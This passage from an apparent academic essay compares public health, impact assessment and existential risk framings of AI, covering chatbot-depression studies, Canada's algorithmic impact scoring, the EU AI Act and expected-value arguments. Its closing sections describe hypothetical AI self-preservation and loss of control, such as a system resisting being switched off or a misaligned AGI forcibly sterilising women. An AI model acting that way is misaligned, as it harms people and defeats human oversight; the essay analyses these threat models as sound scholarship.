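This is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure, provided that the exposure causes the excess. A small relative risk spread over most of a population can account for more cases than a large one confined to a few people, which helps explain why public health focuses so much on common, mildly harmful exposures. With estimates of p and RR, researchers can compare an AI hazard with other causes of the same condition. But nobody can estimate RR for a harm that has never happened, so an epidemiologist who ranks dangers by this formula will leave out extinction, whatever she believes about it. Her omission would be an institutional difference, because it results from the formula.

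A determinant of health is a condition, such as income, housing or information, that shapes how healthy a population is. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* uses income as an example. Richer people can get better health care, reliable transport and fresh food, so income affects health by several routes. Public health writers call such causes "upstream" and often prefer to intervene on them, because an intervention on one downstream consequence does not change the other routes.

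Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, call AI a structural determinant of health. One of their examples, from outside health care, is software that predicts who will repay a bank loan. It may widen gaps in wealth and home ownership, which in turn affect health. *Harnessing Innovation*, a 2026 report from ASPPH, which represents American schools of public health, states that "AI is a determinant of health" and mentions effects on jobs, the environment, information and relationships. Parikh and colleagues think AI is an unusual determinant because it produces new content, adapts to each user in real time, affects several other determinants at once, and changes whenever a company updates a model.

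The concept is so broad that a lending model, a factory's scheduling software and a news feed could all qualify. Public health specialists can therefore claim an interest in nearly any AI system, including many that AI ethicists and impact assessors already study.

### Ambient and personal exposure

Research on air pollution distinguishes ambient exposure, the concentration of a pollutant in the shared environment, from personal exposure, the amount one person takes in. Parikh and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has personal exposure to AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have ambient exposure, because algorithms rank their news, help decide their insurance claim or affect how long they wait in an emergency department. Unlike smog, ambient AI exposure is not tied to a place, since one model update can change it for millions of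 people in different countries. The distinction suggests regulation as a remedy for ambient exposure, and education or behaviour change for personal exposure.

Parikh and colleagues admit that the boundary is blurred, since someone scrolling through a feed has chosen to look at content an algorithm arranged. They also worry that comparing AI to pollution makes AI sound like a poison. AI can improve health, and moderate use might be better than none or heavy use.

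In Parikh and colleagues' scheme, AI can play four causal roles. It is an exposure when a teenager's use of a companion chatbot affects her mood. It is a confounder when it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, as the algorithm that selects what people see can do in a study of social media and depression. It is a mediator when it passes on the effect of something else, such as wealth. People with more money may buy better AI tools, get better health information from them and make better decisions. It is an effect modifier when it changes the strength of another relationship, for instance if good diagnostic software made a doctor's inexperience matter less. The role determines the correct analysis, because researchers who don't adjust for a confounder may find an effect that doesn't exist, and adjusting for a mediator may remove part of a real effect. Parikh and colleagues describe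 the mediator and effect modifier roles as hypotheses that still need direct evidence.

Standard methods also assume that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome. Epidemiologists call violations of this assumption interference, a problem familiar from infectious disease, where one person's vaccination protects others. AI causes interference because algorithms learn from collective behaviour, so what one teenager clicks on can alter what her friends see. If a chatbot also leads her to withdraw from friends who don't use it, and they become lonelier, comparing users with non-users would understate the harm because the non-users were harmed too. Standard methods further assume that everyone receives the same exposure, but a chatbot adapts to each user.

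Parikh and colleagues outline a study of chatbots and depression to show how an epidemiologist would proceed. Participants would be aged 13 to 17, with no previous diagnosis of depression. For twelve months, researchers would record their chatbot use through questionnaires and app logs, then count new depressive episodes, identified by clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. The main difficulties are that teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots, that time with a chatbot replaces other activities, and that the chatbot itself will change during the year.

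Ambient exposure is harder to study. If algorithms affect everybody, p equals 1 and the attributable fraction reduces to (RR − 1)/RR, but researchers have no unexposed group for estimating RR. They would have to compare places or periods instead. Parikh and colleagues suggest using differences in national law, such as China's requirement that recommendation systems let people opt out.

### Evidence on use and depression

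Parikh and colleagues take their exposure data from AmeriSpeak, a survey of 1,163 American adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, against 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Black adults were the most likely to use it for health, at 30%, compared with 16% of white and 9% of Hispanic adults. Any benefit or harm from AI health advice might therefore reach Black Americans first. But the subgroups are small. One had 112 members, and an estimate of 30% from a group that size has a margin of error of more than eight percentage points. The survey can also supply only p, not RR, because it did not link AI use to anyone's health. Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that does.

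Even p is uncertain. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, and only 38% reported personal use of AI. Participants came from opt-in internet panels, and the questions were different. About 32% of people who used AI daily had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 26% of everyone else. Adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, the odds of such symptoms were 1.29 times as high for daily users. Odds are the probability of having symptoms divided by the probability of not having them, and when symptoms are this common, an odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk. The association was strongest at ages 45 to 64. It was not statistically significant at ages 18 to 24, but that group included only 214 daily users.

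The survey counted people who were depressed at the time, not new cases, so it cannot show whether depression or AI use came first. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that their result would look the same if depression led people to use more AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and points in that direction. In that study, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. One study does not settle the question, but anyone who used 1.29 to calculate the attributable fraction could be blaming chatbots for depression that began before people used them.

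### Remedies

Public health usually starts with surveillance, the continuous collection of data on exposures and disease. Parikh and colleagues want health surveys to cover AI as routinely as diet and exercise, and registries of AI exposure like the networks that track side effects of medicines. They also want laws that make companies share data. AI companies keep the records that outsiders would need to study their products, whereas drug companies have to monitor theirs after sale.

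Upstream prevention would change the product or the conditions around it before anyone gets ill, such as by adding safety filters, instead of relying on each teenager to log off. In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise age and time limits because they can shift responsibility to parents and away from regulating harmful content.

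Harm reduction, familiar from needle exchanges, means choosing an imperfect measure that works over an ideal one that faces practical obstacles. Wagner and colleagues apply the idea to AI law. Statutes are enforceable but can quickly become outdated, while "soft law", meaning standards that are often voluntary, can change with the technology. They therefore propose starting with soft law and having governments reward companies that comply. American regulators already use a private body's accreditation standards to help regulate hospitals.

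Other lessons from public health history make voluntary standards look less attractive. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how tobacco and asbestos companies concealed research on their products' harms for decades and how the soda industry funds distracting accounts of sugar's effects, and it predicts much the same from technology companies. Someone with this history in mind would probably want binding rules from the start. California passed such rules for companion chatbots in 2025. Varma (2026) explains in *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm* that operators must disclose to users that they are talking to a machine, follow a protocol when someone mentions suicide, and take extra precautions with minors, and that individuals can sue over violations. Varma, an epidemiologist, doubts that the disclosure will counteract a chatbot's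 emotional realism.

*Emerging shadow health systems* cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and warns that chatbots may sometimes replace regular care. Cultural theory predicted this concern, but it did not predict how much the public health texts would discuss equality.

Wagner and colleagues also want public health experts to help write the rules. They cite Gutierrez and Marchant's review of 638 soft-law frameworks for AI, which identified 78 themes, including five on health but none on public health. This supports their complaint that few frameworks include public health voices, but it does not show that the frameworks neglect the population's health, since a rule about safety or discrimination can protect health without mentioning it. Wagner and colleagues argue that regulating AI without public health "would be disastrous for public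 health". This may be true, but it is also a claim to jurisdiction in Abbott's terms.

### Extinction as a health problem

The most drastic proposal came from Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, published in *BMJ Global Health*. They begin with three ways people could misuse existing kinds of AI: to manipulate and watch populations, to build weapons that choose their own targets, and to replace workers, which matters here because unemployment harms health. This part of the argument is about determinants of health and would be familiar to most people in the field. They then argue that self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could learn the full range of human tasks and make itself more capable, could threaten humanity's existence. They support a moratorium on developing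 it. BMJ Group's press release, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, described a wider moratorium, on AI research in general until proper regulation is in place.

Counting cases cannot justify such a moratorium, so *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious enough possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved it. The authors' other work may help explain their willingness to argue this way. Mitchell chaired the board of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), and another of the five authors, Carlos Umaña, was its co-president. People who campaign against nuclear war already have practice in treating an unprecedented catastrophe as a medical concern. The argument seems to reflect who chose to write the paper more than anything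 they learned from epidemiology, though two careers are not much evidence.

Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, also takes IPPNW, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, as a model. He divides the threats from AGI into misuse, such as the design of new pathogens, and misalignment, in which a system pursues its goal in harmful ways. His examples of misalignment come from his own field. An AGI told to improve maternal health might sterilise women by force, and one told to control infection might quarantine everybody. His reasons for expecting such behaviour are largely those of existential risk researchers, including an "intelligence explosion" and the loss of human control, so the public health frame changes his audience more than his account of the risk. He thinks health professionals could add public trust, experience in explaining risk,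 and the ability to translate abstract dangers into health effects that policymakers understand.

Armitage complains that the medical literature contains very little on AGI, and most official statements from 2025 and 2026 are about other topics. In January 2025, the American Public Health Association released several policy briefs, including one on using AI equitably in the workforce (APHA, 2025). A September 2026 paper publicised by APHA calls for safeguards tailored to different populations. A report from the World Health Organization's European office proposes judging progress by the strength of governance instead of the speed of deployment, according to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) describes a workshop at which more than 30 experts recommended recognising generative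 AI use as a public mental health concern and including mental health in impact assessments. These recommendations are not WHO policy. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a 2026 review, uses the familiar phrase "loss of control" in a different sense, for something that happens to workers whose employers manage them by software.

ASPPH, the association of American schools of public health, comes closest to combining the two concerns. It discusses whether AI is an existential threat or marketing hype, and concludes that people ignore Anthropic's warnings at their peril. But it does not assume that AGI is imminent, and its recommendations are about curricula, classrooms, research practice and university policy. An association of schools can act on these whether or not its members fear extinction, so the recommendations are better evidence of its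 mandate than of its members' beliefs.

The split is partly about scope. Varma thinks the probability of extinction is low today but not zero, and says he is most concerned "at the moment" about chatbots, mental health and suicide. He thinks health agencies must prepare for rare catastrophes while they deal with everyday harms. Federspiel and colleagues could accept most of that, but they would still disagree with many others in public health about whether a danger with no recorded cases justifies stopping a technology now.

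### Research that is slower than its subject

The main objection to treating AI as an exposure is that AI changes faster than researchers can study it. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) opens with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died by suicide in 2017. A London inquest found that online content had contributed to her death, yet scientists are still debating whether and how digital technologies cause harm. AI products can change weekly, so a study may be out of date before it is finished. Perlis and colleagues, for instance, published their spring 2025 survey in January 2026. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, she and Matias also accuse companies of exploiting the delay by demanding causal evidence before they act while declining to fund the research.

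They respond by proposing new ways to gather evidence. The public would report harms to registries, as drivers report car crashes. Panels of experts or affected people would set a "minimum viable evidence" threshold, above which researchers could start testing remedies without waiting for proof of cause. The threshold would be lower for companies that obstruct independent research. Parikh and colleagues add that when a company alters its safety filters or a law takes effect, researchers can compare people's health before and after, which they could not do if the exposure stayed the same. These are good answers to the problem of speed, but a registry doesn't count the people who used the product unharmed, so researchers can't calculate incidence from it. A before-and-after comparison requires knowing what the company changed and when.

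Mansfield and colleagues are more worried about acting too soon. They point out that research on social media relied on self-reported "screen time", which combines homework, friendship and bullying in one number, and they fear that hours spent with AI would be an even worse measure. Governments acted on weak evidence anyway. From 2011 to 2021 South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and six in the morning, and research suggested that the law had no effect. Orben and Matias worry more about leaving children exposed while scientists argue, whereas Mansfield and colleagues also worry that bad rules can distract from harmful content or threaten privacy. Both teams study young people's use of technology, and better data would not fully resolve their disagreement, because it involves a judgement about which error is worse. They agree on testing remedies directly,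 for example by randomly assigning content filters and measuring the effects on children.

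## Impact assessment instruments: AI as a project to be examined before approval

Impact assessors examine a proposed AI system while somebody can still change or refuse it, whereas epidemiologists can measure a chatbot's effects only after people have used it. Since 2019, governments and standards bodies have adapted the assessment procedure for roads and dams to AI, and the resulting forms and guides are the impact assessment community's main texts on AI.

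### The inherited procedure

A proposed road past a marsh illustrates the steps of an impact assessment. Officials begin with screening, deciding whether the project needs an assessment at all. Scoping then settles which effects and alternative routes the assessors will study. Next, the assessors establish a baseline, which describes the marsh today and how it would change without the road. In this invented example, 200 pairs of birds breed there now, and in ten years 180 would breed there without the road and 120 with it. The predicted effect is the difference between the two futures, a loss of 60 pairs. Comparing the future with the road to today would give a loss of 80, but 20 of those pairs would be lost even without the road.

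Someone then has to judge whether losing 60 pairs is significant. Ecologists can report how rare the species is, but where to set the threshold is partly a question of values. The threshold matters because significant effects call for mitigation. Assessors rank the options in a mitigation hierarchy. The developer should first try to avoid the harm, perhaps by moving the road, then minimise what remains, for example by building outside the breeding season, and then restore the ground it damages. As a last resort, it can offset the rest by creating a marsh elsewhere. The public comments on a draft, an authority decides, and monitoring shows whether the predictions were right.

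The procedure does not necessarily stop bad projects. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort, the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to examine environmental harm but lets them approve a harmful project. Supporters count on publicity to deter such projects, and on officials' reluctance to approve something after describing its harms in writing.

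### Canada's questionnaire

According to Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), Canada has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) for federal systems since April 2019. Its users include the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Whether a system is screened depends on its purpose. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

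A department whose system qualifies answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Risk answers can add up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these and questions about impact for 52, so the origin and sensitivity of the data can weigh slightly more than the effects on rights, health, income and the environment put together. Mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points. If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, then

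final score = R, if M is below 61.6 (80% of 77)

final score = 0.85 × R, if M is 61.6 or more

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels applies. The duties differ by level, and some from the April 2023 version of the directive are shown here.

| Level | Score | Outside experts to consult | Can software decide alone? | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
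| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | Yes | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one | Yes | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one | No | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two | No | Treasury Board |

Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but one more point, which could come from a single answer about record-keeping, lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, and moves it to Level II. The department then no longer needs a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system.

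A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is strict on the mitigation questions, where a department gets no credit for not knowing, but lenient on the risk questions, where a department that has not investigated a danger scores lower than one that investigated and found it. Treating an unexamined risk as a low one is the same mistake an epidemiologist would make by recording every missing test result as negative.

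### A visa system from first question to last duty

Canada's immigration department uses software to triage visitor visa applications from abroad. Das, Ahmed and colleagues studied the system's published AIA in *Is This Not Enough?* (2026). The directive covers the software because it makes part of the decision about whether someone may enter the country. It sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse anyone. Officers also make the final decision on each application, and they do not see the triage rules. The department cited these limits among its reasons for rating the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Its answers as a whole put the system at Level II.

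The duties at that level included bias testing, a way for humans to override the software, recourse for applicants and an outside review. Canada's National Research Council did the review and praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency, but recommended experimenting with more complex types such as neural networks. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. An assessment should encourage this kind of choice, though the department might have made it anyway.

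Applicants learn much less from the process than officials do. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, and many records mentioned in the AIA, such as the bias tests, are not public. Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, about 5% of which dealt specifically with visitor visas. One post described a traveller who reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours and was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds. In another, a pregnant woman wanted her parents with her before the birth and did not know whether to reapply immediately or wait until the next year.

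Reddit posters are not a representative sample of applicants, and since officers decide on refusals, these stories do not show that the software harmed anyone. But triage affects who waits and for how long, and for the woman with a due date in November, a delay could matter as much as a refusal. The published assessment gives little detail about how routing changes processing.

### Europe's two instruments and an international standard

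The European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system, rather than on the companies that build it. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in recruitment, education, policing and asylum. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if that harm occurs. It must then notify a supervisory authority of the results, but it does not need the authority's approval.

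None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), moved the start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A ministry could therefore install a fraud detector in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years without an assessment. In its critique *AI Omnibus*, ECNL, a European non-profit law centre, expects companies to rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. It also complains that legislators delayed these assessments without properly assessing the impact of the delay.

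The Omnibus also lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessments that EU privacy law already requires. This saves work, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that it could lead deployers to assess only data protection. Such an assessment could miss other harms, such as a welfare algorithm that handles personal data lawfully but wrongly cuts off families' benefits.

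The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a voluntary method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The method is closer to environmental practice than the Canadian questionnaire is. It begins with a risk analysis that includes "zero questions", such as whether existing processes would solve the problem better than AI. These correspond to the baseline and the alternative routes in the road example. The team can then consult affected people, carry out a fuller assessment and draw up a mitigation plan, and it repeats the process as the system and its surroundings change.

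HUDERIA has no compulsory scoring formula. Assessors consider how serious, reversible and probable a harm is, how many people it affects, and for how long. They can give weight to grave harm to a few people as well as to mild harm to many, whereas the attributable fraction used in public health adds up cases regardless of who bears them. HUDERIA's mitigation hierarchy is avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. For a fraud detector, a city could avoid harm by not building it, mitigate harm by having caseworkers check each flag, restore wrongly stopped benefits, and compensate someone who lost her home in the meantime. This compensation differs from an ecological offset because a new marsh can replace an old one for many purposes, but a benefit to one family does not make up for the eviction of another.

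ISO/IEC 42005:2025, from the two main international standards bodies, is guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should take part, how to document a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and how to record benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society. It complements ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that requires companies to assess the impact of their AI systems and under which they can seek certification. A company might adopt both to reassure customers, without any government involvement. This would give assessors the workplace acceptance that Abbott describes.

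### What a project form leaves out

All four instruments make somebody answerable for a particular system. Canada's questionnaire begins with the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible, and Article 27 requires the deployer to identify the groups at risk. Someone who wants to complain about an algorithm needs to know who runs it, and many complaints fail because that information is missing.

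Assessing one system at a time makes cumulative effects hard to see. Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the five programs make their errors independently, the chance that all five reject the same qualified applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five employers use the same program and it judges each applicant the same way every time, the chance is 1 in 5. Each employer's assessment would report a 20% error rate in both cases, and none would show that in the second case all five employers reject the same fifth of qualified applicants. HUDERIA does prompt assessors to ask whether a system could add to wider harm when others like it are in use, but a single employer may not know what software its competitors have bought.

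Environmental assessors also face this problem. In 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that an agency approving a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage elsewhere. One response to the problem is strategic assessment, which examines a whole plan or programme before anyone proposes individual projects. A government could assess its plan to automate welfare in the same way, though none of the four AI instruments is designed for that.

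General-purpose models are a second difficulty, because an assessor cannot describe the affected groups until somebody chooses a use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) uses Canada's federal AI register to show that several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot built by the country's telecommunications regulator. An employee might use such a tool to tidy an email or to summarise a refugee's file. Only the second use comes close to an administrative decision, and the department may not know about it. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate part, which puts duties on their developers.

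Some risks, such as the race between AI companies, don't belong to any one project, so the city's consultant would leave that race out of her report on welfare fraud software. Extinction also has no natural place on a form about one department's software. These omissions are mostly institutional. For example, Canadian officials could start reporting on cumulative effects next year if the Treasury Board added HUDERIA's questions to the form, without anyone changing their mind about AI. Adding a question about loss of control would achieve less, because a welfare department would have no evidence to answer it with.

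### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish the harms people suffer from impacts, which are what the parties to an assessment agree to measure and take responsibility for. Impacts are proxies for harms, and some are better proxies than others. For example, a road assessment might record traffic noise in decibels at the nearest house, while the family living there complains of lost sleep. Developers, assessors and regulators together construct the impact by choosing the unit, the place and the threshold. If they choose badly, an organisation can account for every impact on its list and still leave people hurt. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues therefore want the people at risk to help decide which impacts are listed.

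Impacts can be constructed and still be real, just as strokes are real even though doctors had to choose the blood pressure at which hypertension begins. The argument that impacts are constructed is strongest where the people who list them have little reason to include a particular harm. In the Canadian case, the immigration department rated its own software, and the applicants who faced the delays were abroad and could not vote.

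Scholars in AI ethics make many of these criticisms. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues presented their argument at FAccT, where the study of the register also appeared. The critics dispute who should define the impacts and what evidence should count, as Abbott's theory predicted. This is only weak evidence for his theory, because cultural theory predicted much the same of egalitarians. The dispute is also milder than a contest for territory, since most critics want to improve assessments and few want to replace the assessors.

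*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) focuses more on what happens inside companies. Regulators have to rely on a firm's own knowledge of its product, which gives the firm discretion over what to look for and how to describe it. Lawyers who want to avoid liability and managers who want to launch on time then influence how the firm carries out the assessment. A requirement to think about social harm early can easily become a document completed after the important decisions. This can happen without anyone lying, for example if engineers learn not to write down worries that a court could later read.

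Selbst still supports assessments because he thinks they have two purposes. One is to make firms consider harm early, which he expects to be difficult in the short term. The other is to create records that regulators can use to learn what firms test and what they miss. These records can be useful even if many firms comply badly, and over time assessments might help change the industry's culture.

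### Compliance and quality

Evidence from the past year mostly supports the pessimistic half of Selbst's argument. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reported that many people who provide or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess or mitigate risks to rights systematically. The finding rests on 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. That is too few to estimate how common the problem is. Article 27 did not yet apply, so the interviews show poor preparation rather than non-compliance. The preparation was partly outside deployers' control because the EU's AI Office has to supply a template, and *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that suggests a participatory method, noted that none existed.

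Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems at 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and that about a quarter of the entries did not specify their data. Many entries listed no risks or limitations, even for software that classifies or summarises, which is certain to make some errors. The researchers warn that this kind of disclosure could turn accountability into a performance. However, a register entry is much shorter than an AIA, so sparse entries do not prove that the underlying assessments are sparse. Internal systems can also cause harm, since a tool that only officials use can still affect members of the public.

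Defenders reply that poor assessments are a reason to improve the process. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, calls assessments good practice and good for business, because they build trust and give companies legal certainty. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities a five-phase method. This might help with the ignorance that FRA found, but it would do little about a manager who wants the project approved. Kaye describes how the Canadian team has repeatedly revised its questions and scoring, as Selbst would hope.

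The defenders' best argument may be that publishing the assessments made this criticism possible. Das and colleagues could compare the visa department's account with applicants' experiences only because Canada requires departments to publish their assessments. The EU will be less open. Public bodies there will generally have to publish a summary of their findings, but police, migration and asylum authorities are exempt even from that. A similar study of a European visa system would therefore be much harder.

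## Existential risk texts: AI as a possible end to humanity's future

Impact assessors start from a project, whereas existential risk researchers start from an outcome, the end of humanity's future, and look for anything that could cause it. They usually put AI near the top of their list, alongside engineered pandemics.

### Two definitions

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, which covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent, drastic destruction of that life's potential for "desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 definition instead covers human extinction and an irreversible decline in humanity's potential to thrive. If AI systems replaced people and built a flourishing civilisation, Ord's definition would count that as a catastrophe, but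 Bostrom's might not, because the machines would also be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Kasirzadeh uses Ord's definition, as most of the literature does.

Neither definition requires anyone to die, so a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might qualify. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population but does not qualify, because Europe recovered. Applying either definition also requires a value judgment about which futures would have been desirable, before anyone estimates a probability.

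### Ranking by expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. This is the same calculation as the engineers' R = P × M, except that the probability may be only an estimate that someone judges reasonable, so the risk of extinction can be compared with malaria.

A large danger is not always the best use of the next dollar. Effective altruists therefore multiply three quantities:

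good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

- scale = good done per 1% of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources per extra dollar

An extra $1 million raises the resources of a field that spends $100 million a year by 1%, but those of a field that spends $100 billion by only 0.001%. If the two problems are equally large and tractable, the money does a thousand times as much good in the smaller field. This helps explain why donors supported AI safety when hardly anyone else did. By the same formula, AI should become a lower priority as its funding grows, unless estimates of the danger rise or the work becomes more tractable.

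Tractability is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody knows what percentage of the alignment problem is solved, so nobody can measure how much more of it a 1% increase in funding would solve.

### People now alive and people not yet born

Two separate arguments put extinction at the top of the ranking. The first counts only people alive today. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, then $41 million saves 8,200 people. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million also saves 8,200 lives on average. A donor who accepts this argument should prefer AI safety if she expects her $41 million to cut the chance of extinction by more than one in a million.

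Bostrom's 2013 paper gave a cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes a billion people on Earth at any time for a billion years, each living for a century. If the donor counts those lives equally, her break-even point falls to just under one in a trillion.

Arguments for reducing the risk that appeal to the interests of people alive today require a substantial probability of catastrophe, but no unusual ethical assumptions. The argument from future generations can work even if the probability is minute, but it assumes that failing to bring people into existence is a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers deny. It also assumes that the effects of today's decisions will last for a very long time.

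The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse for someone who counts only the living, but it also prevents all future generations, so someone who counts them would see most of the loss in that last 1%. Existential risk is therefore a special category mainly for people who give future generations a lot of weight, while others may see it as the extreme end of ordinary catastrophe.

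This disagreement about values may well be substantive, but it may affect fewer decisions than its prominence suggests. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is several per cent and work can reduce it noticeably, both arguments support doing much more of that work, so the decision depends mainly on whether the probability is that high.

### Three pathways

The oldest pathway is loss of control. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very capable AI would not automatically care about people. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips kills people without malice, either to prevent them from turning it off or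 to use their atoms. Critics question whether real systems would pursue a single goal so relentlessly, and language models trained on human writing do not obviously behave this way.

People can misuse an AI even if it follows instructions. A terrorist who wants a new pathogen, for example, would prefer an AI that does exactly what he asks. Kasirzadeh cites work by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether AI could help design toxic compounds resembling the nerve agent VX.

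The third pathway is concentration of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did those jobs, a small group might take control of a country and keep it indefinitely. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations to prevent misuse can increase this risk, because it gives those organisations more power.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

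Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh calls the usual view, that AI would cause such a catastrophe suddenly, the decisive hypothesis. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her MISTER scenario, set in 2040, is named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Fake material has made public argument nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. For example, a government that nobody believes will struggle to manage mass unemployment.

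As a hypothetical example, suppose a society faces ten serious shocks in a century, each with a 0.1% chance of permanently destroying it. The risk over the century is about 1%. If AI weakens institutions so that each shock has a 2% chance instead, the risk rises to about 18%, even if no AI system tries to harm anyone.

The accumulative hypothesis would change how the communities relate to one another. Geoffrey Hinton has said that his worries differ from those of Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, because hers are not "existentially serious". On Kasirzadeh's account, some of them could be. Cumulative effects, which impact assessments of single systems tend to miss, would also become more important. But it is hard to show that the accumulated damage would be permanent. Societies have recovered from plague, war and state collapse, and they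 might also recover from several things going wrong together. Supporters of the decisive hypothesis can at least argue that a superintelligent opponent could prevent recovery.

### What the frame recommends

Nobody could learn from an extinction afterwards, so most of the community's remedies are attempts to act before the first case.

Alignment research follows from the orthogonality thesis, because if intelligence does not bring good goals with it, developers have to supply them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought that most current models were pretty well aligned, but he was still very worried about future ones.

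Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI models for warning signs, such as the ability to break into computers or help with a biological weapon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has extended this testing to how AI companies use AI internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

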